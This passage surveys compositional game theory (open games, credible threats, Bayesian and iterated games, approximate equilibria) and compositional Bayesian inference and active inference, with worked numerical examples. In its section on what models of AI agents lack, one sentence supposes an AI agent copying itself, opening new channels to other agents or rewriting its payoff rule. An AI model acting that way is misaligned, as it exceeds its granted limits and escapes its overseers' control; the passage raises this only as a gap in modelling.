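| First defects | (3, 0) | (1, 1) |

Each player is a decision from (1, 1) to ({C, D}, ℝ), where C stands for cooperating and D for defecting. Neither observes anything, so a strategy is just a move. The two decisions go side by side, and the payoff table is their continuation k. The rule for parallel composition then gives each player a context for every profile:

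| Profile | k₁(C), k₁(D) | k₂(C), k₂(D) | Best response |
|---|---|---|---|
| (C, C) | 2, 3 | 2, 3 | (D, D) |
| (C, D) | 0, 1 | 2, 3 | (D, D) |
| (D, C) | 2, 3 | 0, 1 | (D, D) |
| (D, D) | 0, 1 | 0, 1 | (D, D) |

In the first row, for example, the second player cooperates, so the first player earns 2 by cooperating and 3 by defecting. The best response to every profile is (D, D), so (D, D) is the only profile that is a best response to itself. In each k₁, the first player's move varies while the second player's stays fixed, even if the second player is an exact copy of the first.

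To close the game, we attach the payoff table as a function and use a counit to return the two payoffs to the players. If we replace the table with one that gives both players 2 for going to the same place and 0 otherwise, the game built from the same two decisions has two equilibria, one for each meeting place.

This example also shows that the best response relation of a whole game comes from those of its parts, but its equilibrium does not come from solving the parts separately. Hedges (2017) points out in *Morphisms of open games* that separately solved decisions combine in parallel only if each player's payoff depends on that player's move alone, in which case there is no strategic interaction. For a game like the prisoner's dilemma, a modeller has to find the equilibrium of the whole game and supply it to the theory as a single piece, which can then be combined with others.

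Closing the boundary also discards information, so the structure of a closed game doesn't reveal how many agents went into it. In a game where one player picks a number from 1 to 4 and earns that number, there are four strategies and the best response is always 4. Ghani and colleagues treat two open games as equal if they match after relabelling strategies, so this one-player game equals the prisoner's dilemma. They regard this as a technical side effect, which a more refined version of the theory avoids by keeping the relabelling as an arrow between two distinct games. The two games are still isomorphic in that version.

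### An entry game with an empty threat

Suppose one firm, the incumbent, has a market to itself, and another, the entrant, may enter it. If the entrant stays out, it earns 0 and the incumbent earns 2. If the entrant enters, the incumbent can either accommodate it, so that both earn 1, or start a price war, so that both earn −1.

The entrant is a decision G from (1, 1) to ({out, in}, ℝ). Everything after its move is in a second piece H, from ({out, in}, ℝ) to (1, 1), made up of the incumbent, the payoff table and the counits. Inside H, a copying function sends the entrant's move to both the incumbent and the payoff table. The incumbent's strategy τ specifies a reply to each move, but only its reply to "in" affects anyone's payoff.

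The coutility that H returns is the entrant's payoff. This gives the entrant the continuation k_τ(out) = 0, with k_τ(in) = 1 if the incumbent plans to accommodate and k_τ(in) = −1 if it plans to fight. The incumbent, for its part, gets the entrant's actual move as its history. There are four cases to check:

| Entrant | Incumbent's plan for entry | Entrant's payoff: out, in | Incumbent's payoff after the actual move: accommodate, fight | Equilibrium? |
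|---|---|---|---|---|
| In | Accommodate | 0, 1 | 1, −1 | Yes |
| In | Fight | 0, −1 | 1, −1 | No |
| Out | Accommodate | 0, 1 | 2, 2 | No |
| Out | Fight | 0, −1 | 2, 2 | Yes |

In the last row, the incumbent threatens a price war and the entrant stays away. The threat isn't credible, because if the entrant came in, the incumbent would lose 1 by fighting and earn 1 by accommodating. But the rule for sequential composition tests the incumbent's strategy only after the history P_G(σ, x), which here is "out". After that move the incumbent earns 2 whatever it planned to do, so any plan counts as a best response.

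Ordinary Nash equilibrium has the same weakness, so the composite reproduces the standard theory. Game theorists rule out empty threats with a stricter concept, *subgame perfect equilibrium*. It requires the strategies to form a Nash equilibrium in every subgame, including those that begin after a move nobody makes. Only the strategies in the first row meet this requirement.

### Morphisms and credible threats

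One repair is to change the rule for sequential composition, as Hedges and colleagues did in their 2016 paper for economists. Their rule requires τ to be an equilibrium of H after every strategy G's players could have used, not only after σ. It rejects the threat, since fighting is a bad reply to "in". Hedges later wrote that an attempt of this kind had failed because the modified operation and parallel composition don't form a symmetric monoidal category, and so don't support string diagrams.

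The modified rule breaks the law about the two cooks, under which grouping a recipe by vegetable or by stage gives the same result. Suppose two games are played side by side, each with a first and a second mover, and payoffs depend on all four moves. If we group by stage, the rule tests the second movers after every pair of first moves. If we group by game, it tests each second mover after every first move in its own game, while the first mover in the other game keeps to its strategy. Grouping by stage gives the stricter test, so the same diagram can have two different sets of equilibria.

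In *A Compositional Treatment of Iterated Open Games*, Ghani, Kupke and colleagues (2017) keep the composition rule unchanged and add an operation on games. Given a set A of possible earlier moves and a game H, the operation forms a new game whose strategies assign a strategy of H to each element of A. The new game is in equilibrium only if every assigned strategy is an equilibrium of H in its own context. If A is {out, in}, the incumbent's reply to entry must be an equilibrium in the context of entry even when the entrant stays out.

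*Morphisms of open games* keeps the original game and finds its subgame perfect equilibria from the relations between games. So far open games have been arrows, but Hedges also treats them as objects, with *morphisms* as the arrows between them. For two games with the same boundary, a morphism is a function from the strategy profiles of one to those of the other. It must leave play and coplay unchanged and send best responses to best responses, so it also sends equilibria to equilibria. For games with different boundaries, a morphism also includes a pair of lenses that connect the boundaries. These lenses run in the opposite direction to the morphism, a choice that Hedges defends by pointing to its results.

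The simplest game has no players and the trivial boundary (1, 1). A morphism from this game to G is called a *state* of G. It amounts to a profile σ and a continuation k such that σ is an equilibrium in the context (x, k) for every history x. For a single decision, σ is a strategy that picks a best move after every possible observation, including those that never occur.

States can be joined in sequence. If τ is a state of H with continuation k, and σ is a state of G with continuation k_τ, then (σ, τ) is a state of H ∘ G with continuation k. This generalises *backward induction*, the method of solving the last move first and working back. Hedges proves that for finite sequential games in which everyone sees all earlier moves, the states of the whole game are its Nash equilibria, and the equilibria formed by joining a state of each decision are exactly the subgame perfect ones.

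In the entry game, a state of H must have a best reply to "in" as well as to "out", so the incumbent has to accommodate entry. This gives k_τ(in) = 1 and k_τ(out) = 0, and the only state of G for this continuation is "in". The profile in which the entrant stays out under threat of a price war is still a state of the whole game, which has only one, trivial history. But it can't be formed by joining a state of G to a state of H, because the incumbent's strategy in it isn't a state of H. In this game, the equilibria of the whole that can't be built from equilibria of the parts are exactly those that rest on empty threats.

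Hedges works through a harder version in which both firms choose at the same time whether to fight after entry, and the game ends if the entrant stays out. This requires an operation in which the history determines which of several games is played. A state of the combined game consists of a state of each of those games, so no dummy reply to "out" is needed. The game has one subgame perfect equilibrium, in which the entrant comes in and both firms accommodate, and two other Nash equilibria, in which the entrant stays out. The simultaneous stage again has to be solved as a whole before backward induction can use it.

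### Why wires bend only one way

A counit bends a forward wire backward. The opposite bend, a *unit*, would go from (1, 1) to (X, X). It would take a value coming back from the future and send it forward, where players could observe it. In the entry game, the entrant could then see its profit before deciding whether to enter.

A piece without players cannot do this. Such a piece is a lens, and a lens from (1, 1) to (X, X) has a forward map from 1 to X and a backward map from X to 1. The forward map picks out one element of X, which stays the same whatever value later comes back. Because a lens computes forward first and backward second, it excludes loops in which a player's move depends on its own consequences.

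Hedges (2017), in *Coherence for lenses and open games*, calls categories with this one-way bend *teleological*, after *telos*, Aristotle's word for the goal towards which something acts. He also proves that two diagrams represent the same game if we can deform one into the other without ever creating the forbidden bend. A function can slide around a permitted bend, since applying f to x and returning the result is the same as returning x and applying f on the way back. *Towards Functorial Language-Games* (2018) notes that only functions have such a reversed form, so players cannot slide around the bend.

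The theorem doesn't hold in the other direction, and many games that an economist would consider equivalent have different diagrams. For example, squaring every payoff in a game where all payoffs are positive leaves the best responses unchanged but adds a box to the diagram. Hedges also accepts as "reasonable" the common complaint that a diagram alone gives no information about a game's equilibria. Finding them still requires calculating the best response relation.

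The forbidden bend becomes possible if we put a player there who chooses a guess in X and aims to match the value that comes back. Suppose we bend a wire carrying x back with a counit and then forward with this player. The value that comes back is x, so the only equilibrium guess is x, and in equilibrium the doubly bent wire behaves like a straight one. Out of equilibrium, the guess can be anything. *The algebra of predicting agents* (2018) examines whether we could treat games as the same whenever they behave alike in every Nash equilibrium. It finds that we can't, because replacing each of two games with one that matches it in this sense can change the equilibrium behaviour of their composite. We can safely replace a part only with one that behaves the same way in every context, including contexts in which the players make mistakes.

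## Open games with uncertainty, repetition and approximate equilibria

In the open games described so far, players choose definite moves, nothing happens by chance, everyone knows the payoffs, and play eventually ends. Each decision also counts as a separate player, so nobody can plan two moves together. These restrictions rule out poker, auctions and most negotiations.

They also rule out some very small games. In *matching pennies*, two players each show one side of a coin. The first player wins a penny if the sides match, and the second wins one if they differ. Whatever the players show, one of them would rather have shown the other side, so the game has no equilibrium in definite moves.

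*Compositional Game Theory with Mixed Strategies* (Ghani, Kupke and colleagues, 2020) solves this problem by making the equilibrium function pick out *mixed strategies*, which are probability distributions over strategies. Play and coplay stay the same. If the players show heads with probabilities p and q, the first expects to win (2p − 1)(2q − 1) pennies and the second expects to lose the same amount. The only equilibrium is p = q = ½. The players have to randomise independently, because otherwise the result of joining three games in parallel could depend on which two were joined first.

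### Chance and private information

In *Bayesian open games*, Bolt, Hedges and Zahn (2019) also allow chance events in the environment and players who know different things. They build games from optics because lenses can fail when events are random, and they also had to repair the context.

Suppose three players move simultaneously. The second and third see the same coin toss and report it, and the first bets on whether their reports will match. To find the first player's context, we fill in the strategies of the other two. If we fill them in together, the reports always match. If we fill in the third player and then the second, using only the probabilities of what each one sees, we lose the correlation between their observations and calculate that the reports match half the time. The first player's best bet would then depend on how we grouped the others.

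The new context keeps that link. It consists of a set Θ of hidden states, a joint probability distribution p over Θ and the player's observations X, and a function k that gives the payoff (possibly random) for each hidden state and move. A player who observes x updates by Bayes' rule:

p(θ | x) = p(θ, x) / (the sum of p(θ′, x) over all θ′)

A strategy is a best response if, after every observation with positive probability, it maximises the expected payoff under the updated belief. In an example from the paper, two coins are biased towards the same side, each landing on it 75% of the time, but the player doesn't know which side it is. The player sees one coin land heads and has to guess how the other landed. The probability that the other coin landed heads is now 5/8, so the player should guess heads.

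An auction shows how two such players fit together. Two bidders each value a painting at 2 or 4, with equal probability and independently, and know only their own value. Bids are whole numbers, the higher bidder wins and pays their own bid, and a coin toss settles ties. Suppose the rival bids 1 with a value of 2, and 2 with a value of 4. The other bidder's expected gains are:

| Bidder's value | Bid 0 | Bid 1 | Bid 2 | Bid 3 |
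|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 0.25 | 0 | −1 |
| 4 | 0 | 0.75 | 1.5 | 1 |

The best reply is to bid 1 when the value is 2 and bid 2 when the value is 4, just as the rival does. If both bidders follow this strategy, they are in equilibrium.

Each bidder in the open game is an agent that observes a value and chooses a bid. A copying function also sends the value to the payoff rule. From one bidder's side, x is their own value and θ is the rival's. The continuation k uses the rival's strategy to turn θ into a bid, then runs the auction. To model bidders with similar tastes, we change only p. If the two values are equal three times out of four, a bidder with a value of 4 still does best by bidding 2, but the expected gain falls to 1.25.

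Bolt and colleagues show that any standard Bayesian game, in which players have private information and share a common prior, can be written in this form. Their agents start with a correct prior and update it without error. The equilibrium condition also doesn't test a strategy after observations that have zero probability, so the entry game still has an equilibrium that relies on the empty threat.

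### Games that never end

The original framework had no way to build an endlessly repeated prisoner's dilemma from a single round. *A Compositional Treatment of Iterated Open Games* does this with a *coalgebra*, a rule that unfolds something one step at a time. An endless sequence of moves, for example, unfolds into a first move and another endless sequence. Similarly, if G is one round and Y is its set of moves, the endless game G_ω unfolds into one round followed by the endless game again:

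G_ω ≅ (Y → G_ω) ∘ G

The arrow stands for the operation from the previous section that provides a strategy for every possible earlier move. G_ω is the *final* game among all those that unfold in this way, meaning that each of the others maps into it in exactly one way. A strategy for G_ω gives a one-round strategy for every finite list of past moves.

The definition of equilibrium is circular. A strategy is in equilibrium if its first round is in equilibrium given how play will continue, and the rest of the strategy is in equilibrium after every possible first move. If we started from an empty set and added strategies that meet this condition, we would never add any. The paper therefore takes the largest set that satisfies the condition, so a strategy is in equilibrium unless it fails in some round.

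One strategy is to cooperate until someone defects and then defect forever. If both players follow it, with the earlier payoffs and a discount factor β, a player who keeps cooperating earns 2/(1 − β) in total. A player who defects earns 3 now and 1 in every later round, for a total of 3 + β/(1 − β). Cooperating is at least as good if β is ½ or more. After a defection, each player expects the other to defect whatever they do, so defecting is best. So if β is at least ½, neither player can gain by deviating from the strategy in any round.

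The definition works for any payoff function on infinite sequences, with or without discounting. However, it tests only one change at a time, so it can accept a strategy that a player could improve by changing many choices together. Suppose a single player earns 1 for choosing C in every round and 0 otherwise. "Always choose D" counts as an equilibrium because changing any one choice still earns 0, even though "always choose C" would earn 1. This can't happen with discounting and bounded payoffs, because very late rounds hardly affect the total.

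The construction also assumes that each round passes payoffs back unchanged and that no outside state carries over between rounds. It doesn't cover, for example, a game in which players gradually use up a fishery.

### Separating players from the arena

Suppose one person chooses left or right twice, and earns 1 for two lefts, 2 for two rights and 0 for a mixture. They should choose right twice. If we model the choices as made by two separate players who receive the same payoff, two lefts is also an equilibrium, because neither player gains by switching alone.

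*Translating Extensive Form Games to Open Games with Agency* (Capucci, Ghani and colleagues, 2021) corrects this by splitting a game into an *arena* and *selection functions*. The arena is a parametrised lens with a side port through which strategies enter and rewards leave. A selection function takes the reward for each available strategy and returns the acceptable strategies. Before attaching selection functions, a modeller can connect several decisions to one player, or copy one choice to several points in the arena to model a player who can't tell those points apart. With these operations, the paper translates any finite game tree, including one with imperfect information, into an open game with the same Nash equilibria.

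The selection functions have to be added after the arena has been composed from its parts, because preferences don't compose. A rule for the best first choice and a rule for the best second choice don't give a rule for the best pair, so two players that already have selection functions can't be merged into one.

In *Diegetic Representation of Feedback in Open Games*, Capucci (2023) objected that open games with agency "have no agents". Gradient descent in a neural network is a lens plugged into the side port, but the selection function in these games remains outside the diagram. Capucci moves the players' reasoning inside the game, hence "diegetic", a term from the study of narrative for what exists inside the world of a story. Each backward wire now carries a whole payoff function instead of a single payoff, so the coplay function follows from the play function, much as the backward pass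 of a network follows from its forward pass. Each player becomes a lens that receives a payoff function and returns the acceptable strategies, and the fixed points of the whole system are the Nash equilibria.

Conflict enters through Capucci's *Nashator*. It takes a payoff function u on pairs of strategies, together with the current pair (x, y), and splits u into u(–, y), in which only the first strategy varies, and u(x, –), in which only the second does. When both players defect in the prisoner's dilemma, the full payoff table shows that they would each earn 2 instead of 1 if both cooperated. After the split, each player sees only that cooperating alone would earn 0. We can always use the Nashator to break up a coalition, but no standard operation forms one, because its members have to agree on how to share the payoffs.

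### How errors grow

Exact equilibria often take too much computation to find, and real payoffs are rarely known exactly. *A Category Theoretic Approach to Compositional Approximation in Game Theory* (Ghani, 2025) defines an approximate version T_ε(G) of a game G. A strategy is an equilibrium of T_ε(G) with payoff function k if it is an exact equilibrium of G with some payoff function k′ that differs from k by at most ε everywhere.

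For example, if two moves are worth 10 and 9, the worse one is acceptable at ε = 0.5, because lowering the 10 and raising the 9 by 0.5 each makes them equal. An approximately best move may therefore fall short of the best by up to 2ε.

When games run in parallel, approximating the whole is the same as approximating each part:

T_ε(G ⊗ H) = T_ε(G) ⊗ T_ε(H)

This holds as long as we can always tell whether two moves are the same, as we can with finite sets of moves. The tolerance doesn't grow with the number of games, but it applies to each payoff separately, so the combined loss of many players can still be large.

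In sequence, only one direction holds:

T_ε(H ∘ G) ⊆ T_ε(H) ∘ T_ε(G)

Every approximate equilibrium of the whole game consists of approximate equilibria of its parts, but some combinations of the parts' approximate equilibria are not approximate equilibria of the whole. Suppose the second of two players picks A, B or C, for a payoff of 1, 0 or 2 respectively, and the first player loses whatever the second gains. The second player plans to pick A if the first goes left and B if the first goes right. The first player goes left.

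Each player is 1 short of their best, so each passes separately at ε = 0.5. For the whole game to pass, one set of revised values must satisfy both players. The first mover needs A to be worth no more than B, which can rise only to 0.5 at this ε, and the second needs A to be worth at least as much as C, which can fall only to 1.5. A would have to be at most 0.5 and at least 1.5, so the whole game does not pass until ε reaches 1.

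The sequential result also requires that coplay never enlarge differences between payoffs. A stage that multiplied payoffs by ten when passing them back would turn an error of 0.1 into an error of 1. Ghani writes that errors in sequential games grow by a bounded amount, but does not give the bound. The one-way result is still useful for safety, because if every combination of approximate equilibria of the parts is acceptable, then so is every approximate equilibrium of the whole.

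### Games that unlock other games

*Game Petri Nets* (Zhu, 2026) attaches small games to some of the places in a Petri net, the diagram of moving tokens from the first section. The outcome of each game produces tokens that can start, delay or block other games. A token is a task, a resource or a certificate, not a player. In a pipeline of AI agents, for example, one stage might have to produce a "verified" token before the next can begin.

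If only one game is active at a time, a fixed set of strategies is an equilibrium of the whole exactly when it is an equilibrium of each local game after we add the value of what follows to the payoffs. This added value resembles the continuation in an open game, and Zhu presents the result as a special case of standard theory. It reduces computation, since the total is the sum of the amounts needed for the local games instead of their product. In an earlier study of a company network with 39 segments, which Zhu cites, splitting up the model reduced it from roughly 10²⁵ nodes to about 10⁴.

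The net also supports guarantees that don't depend on what the players want. A *guard* is a condition that a transition must meet before it can fire. It can make an outcome unreachable under every strategy, while incentives can only make the outcome less attractive. In Zhu's cyberattack example, decoys lower the attacker's expected gain but leave the target reachable, whereas a lockdown can make it unreachable. This difference matters for AI agents because a guard still works if the agents fail to play an equilibrium.

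Zhu says that open games compose exactly but have no built-in notion of shared resources, synchronisation or reachability. He regards open games and his own method as complementary, since an open game could describe the flow of information inside a single place. When several games run at once, his method's safety guarantees still hold, but the simple approach of solving one place at a time no longer works.

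### What models of AI agents still lack

None of these extensions explains how players reach an equilibrium. *From open learners to open games* (2019) points out that repeatedly applying the best response relation usually doesn't lead to one. In matching pennies, for example, players who always choose the best response to each other's last move cycle forever. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026) lists a related open problem, which is to find the largest class of games with partly shared interests in which independent learners converge.

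Learning also undermines commitment. The supplier in the previous section could name a price and rely on two firms to respond. If the supplier is an AI system whose owner can retrain it after the firms respond, the price was never fixed, and the diagram shows the wrong order of play. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* argues more generally that the credibility of a commitment then depends on the training process rather than on the game.

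None of these models limits or penalises computation. A maximising player compares every available move, and a Bayesian one also updates its beliefs perfectly. Ghani's ε measures how much a player loses by choosing imperfectly, but not how much computation it takes to choose that well. A modeller who wants a cruder rule than maximisation has to supply it from outside the model.

The theory also doesn't determine which equilibrium to expect when there are several. Hedges notes that an open game has one solution concept built in, and under that concept, meeting at either place is an equilibrium of the meeting-place game. Bayesian open games can include a public signal that both players use to decide where to go, but the modeller has to add it. Zhu keeps the choice of equilibrium in a separate layer, which at least makes the assumption explicit.

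Players can change a game's structure only in ways the modeller has listed. Capucci and colleagues let players vote on which arena to enter, and Zhu's tokens determine which game comes next, but every arena and game is in the diagram from the start. An AI agent might copy itself, open a new channel to another agent or rewrite the payoff rule. Representing this would require moves that produce a new diagram, and none of these frameworks has an operation for that.

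## Bayesian inference and active inference built from parts

A player in a Bayesian open game updates its beliefs perfectly in a single step, no matter how complicated the world it observes is, but brains and computers have to work in stages. Toby St Clere Smithe, who spoke at the 2021 summit, has tried to build belief updating from smaller updates, and then to build agents from the result. In *July 7* (Perrone, 2020), a discussion thread about one of his talks, he wrote that he wanted to know how simple parts, such as the standard circuits of the cortex, make up a complicated agent, and how self-sustaining systems join into larger ones such as corporations.

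### Random processes as arrows

A doctor wants to know whether a patient has an infection (H). The infection often leaves a marker (M) in the blood, which a test (D) usually detects. Half of the doctor's patients are infected. The marker appears in 80% of infected patients and 40% of the others. The test comes back positive for 90% of patients with the marker and 10% of those without it.

Each step is an arrow that takes an input and returns a probability for every possible output. To compose two arrows, we multiply the probabilities along each route and add the products. An infected patient can test positive with the marker or without it, so the probability of a positive test is 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.74. For an uninfected patient it is 0.42.

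A *Markov category* is a symmetric monoidal category suited to processes of this kind. Each object has an arrow that copies it and another that discards it. Running a process and discarding the output must be the same as discarding the input, which for a table of probabilities means that the probabilities for each input add up to 1. *Causal and Compositional Abstraction* (2026) uses these tables to represent causal models. Copying the result of one coin toss is different from tossing twice, as we saw when a coin toss broke the composition rule for lenses. In a diagram, this means we can't slide a copying arrow past a random box.

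### Running a process backwards

*Bayesian inversion* reverses an arrow, so that it leads from an observed effect to its probable causes. The reversal depends on a *prior*, the probabilities we gave the causes beforehand. For an arrow c from X to Y and a prior π on X, Bayes' rule gives the inverse:

c†_π(x | y) = c(y | x) π(x) / (the sum of c(y | x′) π(x′) over all x′)

Suppose the patient tests positive. If we first compose the two steps and then invert, the probability of infection is 0.5 × 0.74 / 0.58, or about 0.638. We can also invert one step at a time:

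1. Push the prior forward. The marker has probability 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.6.
2. Invert the test, using 0.6 as the prior. After a positive result the marker has probability 0.54 / 0.58, or about 0.931.
3. Invert the marker step, using the original prior. The probability of infection is about 0.667 with the marker and 0.25 without it.
4. Average the two. This gives 0.931 × 0.667 + 0.069 × 0.25, again about 0.638.

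Smithe's theorem, which gave *Bayesian Updates Compose Optically* (2020) its title, is that this always works. If d is a second arrow and c∗π is the prior pushed forward through c, then

(d ∘ c)†_π = c†_π ∘ d†_{c∗π}

This is the composition rule for lenses. A *Bayesian lens* pairs an arrow with a rule that turns each prior into a reversed arrow. It is exact if the rule is Bayesian inversion and approximate otherwise. When lenses are composed, priors travel forward and updated beliefs travel back. The second inversion uses c∗π as its prior, just as a network's second layer uses the first layer's output as its input. Using 0.5 instead of 0.6 as the prior for the marker would have given 0.625. The theorem holds except at observations with zero probability, for which Bayes' rule gives no answer.

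*Compositional Active Inference I* (2021) notes that even exact Bayesian lenses generally break the laws that programmers' lenses obey. When someone writes a new phone number into the record, the screen then shows that number. But if the doctor updates on a positive test and pushes the new belief forward again, the predicted probability of a positive test is 0.62, not 1.

In the third step above, the marker was uncertain. *Active Inference in String Diagrams* (Tull, Kleiner and Smithe, 2023) describes two ways to update on an uncertain observation. *Jeffrey updating* works out the answer for each possible observation and averages the answers, as the doctor did. *Pearl updating* averages first and then applies Bayes' rule. The two can differ unless the observation is certain, and the paper leaves open which one suits a model of the mind.

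In the doctor's example, the right update rule depends on what the test passes back. If it sends its updated belief about the marker (0.931 and 0.069), Jeffrey updating gives the correct 0.638. If it sends only how well each possibility explains the result (0.9 and 0.1), Pearl updating gives 0.638. Swapping the rules gives 0.647 in the first case and 0.625 in the second. Two correctly built parts can therefore give a wrong answer together if the numbers one sends are not the kind the other is built to receive.

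### Free energy

Exact inversion becomes expensive quickly. With 30 yes-or-no causes, the sum in Bayes' rule has over a billion terms. *Variational inference* avoids the sum by starting with a guess q about the causes and improving it. It scores the guess by its *variational free energy*. For an observation y,

F(q) = the average of log q(x) − log p(x, y), for x drawn from q

= KL(q, p(x | y)) − log p(y)

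The first line needs only p(x, y), the probability of a cause together with the observation, which the model supplies directly. In the second line, KL is the *Kullback–Leibler divergence*, or relative entropy, which is zero if two distributions are the same and positive otherwise. The other term, −log p(y), measures how surprising the observation is. It doesn't depend on q, so lowering F brings q closer to the exact answer.

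After the positive test, a guess of 0.5 for the probability of infection gives a free energy of 0.584 (using natural logarithms), and a guess of 0.9 gives 0.726. Free energy is lowest, at 0.545, when the guess equals the exact posterior probability, 0.638.

### Choosing actions by inference

*Active inference*, a theory developed by the neuroscientist Karl Friston and collaborators, applies the same method to action. In place of a reward function, the agent has a distribution C over future observations, which gives high probability to the outcomes it prefers. The agent treats its own policy as another hidden cause and infers which policy it is probably following, given what it has observed and assuming that it will get what it prefers.

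The standard formula gives each policy a a probability proportional to

E(a) × e^(−F(a) − G(a))

Here E(a) measures how habitual the policy a is, and F(a) is the free energy of the observations so far if the agent is following a. The *expected free energy* G(a) is the sum of two terms. One is the uncertainty that would remain about future observations if the agent knew the hidden state of the world. The other is the divergence of the predicted observations from C. A policy therefore scores well if it leads to clear observations that match the agent's preferences.

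Earlier accounts justified this formula heuristically. Tull and colleagues derive it from a diagram of the exact calculation by splitting the diagram into a present and a future part and replacing each part with a free energy. Both replacements are approximations, and they leave the question of how good the approximations are to future work.

The approximation can change which policy looks best. Suppose C gives a warm room probability 0.9 and a cold one 0.1. An agent can switch on a reliable heater, switch on one that fails 10% of the time, or do nothing, which leaves the room warm 30% of the time. The agent has no habits, its past observations favour no policy, and it reads the temperature exactly.

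| Policy | Probability of a warm room | Exact plan | Free energy plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reliable heater | 1 | 43.7% | 39.9% |
| Unreliable heater | 0.9 | 39.8% | 44.3% |
| Nothing | 0.3 | 16.5% | 15.8% |

The exact calculation favours the reliable heater, which always produces the preferred outcome. Expected free energy favours the unreliable one because its failure rate matches the 10% probability that C assigns to a cold room. Anyone specifying an AI system's goals as a distribution would have to decide whether the system should produce the most likely outcomes or reproduce the whole distribution.

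### How far free energy composes

If a brain minimises free energy at every level, from single neurons upwards, then the free energy of the whole should follow from that of its parts. *Approximate Inference via Fibrations of Statistical Games* (Smithe, 2023) examines this using *statistical games*, each of which is a Bayesian lens with a loss function that scores the inference for each prior and observation. When two games compose, the total loss is the second game's loss plus the average of the first game's loss over the second game's inferred distribution for the variable connecting them.

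Relative entropy composes exactly by this rule, provided that the composite keeps a copy of the middle variable. The copy is necessary because an inference could be wrong about the marker, ignore it, and still be right about the infection. Without the copy, the total would omit the error in the first step.

Free energy composes only laxly in this version. Each game's loss includes the surprise of its own observation, and the first game's observation is the middle variable, which nobody outside the chain observes. In the doctor's example with exact inference, the average free energy is 0.539 for the marker step and 0.545 for the test. Their sum, 1.084, exceeds the whole chain's free energy of 0.545 by 0.539, which is the surprise of the marker.

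Smithe and Perin (2025), in *AutoBayes*, remove this gap by splitting the loss into an *energy*, which measures how badly the causes explain the observation, and an *entropy*, which measures how spread out the guess is. Energies add, while entropies compose by the averaging rule. The prior becomes a separate piece with its own energy, so no piece counts the surprise of the middle variable. The loss of the whole chain is then

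F_whole(π, z) = F_d(c∗π, z) + the average of F_c(π, y), for y drawn from d's guess

and this holds exactly.

| Piece | Free energy in the 2023 version | Free energy in the 2025 version |
|---|---|---|
| Prior on infection | (included in the next row) | 0.693 |
| Infection to marker | 0.539 | −0.154 |
| Marker to test | 0.545 | 0.006 |
| Sum of the pieces | 1.084 | 0.545 |
| Whole chain | 0.545 | 0.545 |

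Composition is still lax when inferences are placed side by side. Suppose two people live together, and nine times in ten they are either both infected or both uninfected. Each has a 50% chance of infection, and both test positive. A joint calculation gives each of them a 73% chance of infection and puts the chance that exactly one is infected at 9%. Two separate inferences can use only each person's own prior, so they put these chances at 64% and 46%. The free energies of the separate inferences add up to 1.09. Under the joint prior, their combined guess has a free energy of 1.52, and the best possible guess has 1.03. Smithe and Perin relate the gap between 1.09 and 1.52 to the *mutual information* between the parts, which is how much one reveals about the other.

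The pieces also can't minimise their losses in isolation. If the test in the 2025 version minimises only its own term, it gives the marker a probability of 0.9. Its own loss falls from 0.006 to 0, but the loss of the whole rises from 0.545 to 0.551, and the estimate for infection is wrong, at 0.625. Smithe and Perin recognise that, in general, each piece's loss depends on the others' adjustable parameters through the priors and beliefs that pass between them, so gradients compose only laxly. Software would have to account for the missing terms.

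Tull and colleagues also prove that free energy adds up when models are joined in sequence or in parallel. Their parallel result is exact because they assume the two models' beliefs are independent. They conclude that an agent can minimise its overall free energy by minimising it within each component. Given the example, this is true only if the components keep adjusting to one another and are correlated only through what passes along the wires.

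The practical aim of *AutoBayes* is to do for Bayesian models what automatic backpropagation did for neural networks. Researchers often derive the loss function for a complex model by hand, but the chain rule would let a program assemble it from the losses of the parts. Smithe and Perin show that several known methods fit this framework, including expectation-maximisation, a standard way to fit models with hidden variables. But pushing priors forward exactly takes about as much computation as exact inversion, so the framework also needs approximations. They left the software to future work.

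### Agents with typed interfaces

A statistical game describes inference but not action. *Polynomial Life* (2022) translates these games into processes that run in time and can take actions, but it treats each game as self-contained and leaves composing them to future work.

*Structured Active Inference* (Smithe, 2024) proposes a way to model agents whose connection to the world changes, such as someone who gets on a bicycle. Standard active inference gives an agent fixed sets of observations and actions, and has no agreed way to describe such changes. Smithe gives each agent an *interface*, in which the inputs it can receive depend on its current configuration. For example, you receive different sense data with your eyes closed than with them open.

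An agent then consists of a *generative model*, which takes actions and predicts observations, and a controller, which takes the predicted observations and chooses actions. The controller's update rule performs inference, and its output rule is the policy. Joined together, the model and controller form a closed system that the agent can run forward to predict the results of a policy.

Because only some actions are available in each configuration, a policy must be a sequence in which each action is possible after the one before it. A computer can check this before the agent acts, much as a compiler checks that a program never adds a number to a word. Smithe also wants to state goals and constraints as logical conditions on an agent's behaviour, and to judge whether they hold in a given context. He describes manager agents that pass these conditions to simpler agents.

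These checks would give weaker assurance than the word "safe" suggests. Type-checking guarantees only that a policy is legal at the interface, and a legal sequence of actions can still do harm. A proof about what happens in the generative model applies to the world only as far as the model is accurate.

Smithe also sketches *meta-agents*, whose actions change an agent's own model or interface. Open games had no operation for this. A meta-agent would choose the structure that best explains its observations, but the designer still has to specify the possible structures. Smithe presented all of this as work in progress, with constructions and small examples but no running agent.

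The main follow-up on inference is *AutoBayes*, which doesn't cover action. *Compositional Inference for Bayesian Networks and Causality* (2025) continues the categorical study of probabilistic reasoning. *Compositional Program Verification with Polynomial Functors in Dependent Type Theory* (2026) develops something close to Smithe's typed policies, but for ordinary programs, which have no beliefs and do not plan. It attaches conditions to the same kind of interface, stating what must hold before and after each call, and shows that proofs about program modules compose in the same way as the modules.

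Active inference is also moving towards engineering. *Active Inference for Physical AI Agents* (2026) draws on new work on minimising expected free energy by passing messages between the parts of a model. Tull and colleagues had left such algorithms out of their diagrams.

### Objections to the free energy principle

The *free energy principle* is the claim that we can interpret any dynamical system as performing Bayesian inference about its surroundings, which goes well beyond using free energy as a loss function. The argument requires a *Markov blanket*, a set of boundary states such that, once we know them, learning about the inside of the system reveals nothing more about the outside.

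Biehl, Pollock and Kanai (2021), in *A Technical Critique of Some Parts of the Free Energy Principle*, found that different papers had defined the Markov blanket in ways that are not equivalent. They also found that crucial steps in the argument, which rewrite a system's equations of motion, do not hold in general without extra, previously unstated assumptions. They gave counterexamples to the argument's original central lemma and showed that, where the lemma does hold, the system's supposed guess about the outside must equal the true long-run probabilities given the blanket. They concluded that the Bayesian interpretation, which depends on this equality, was not sufficiently justified.

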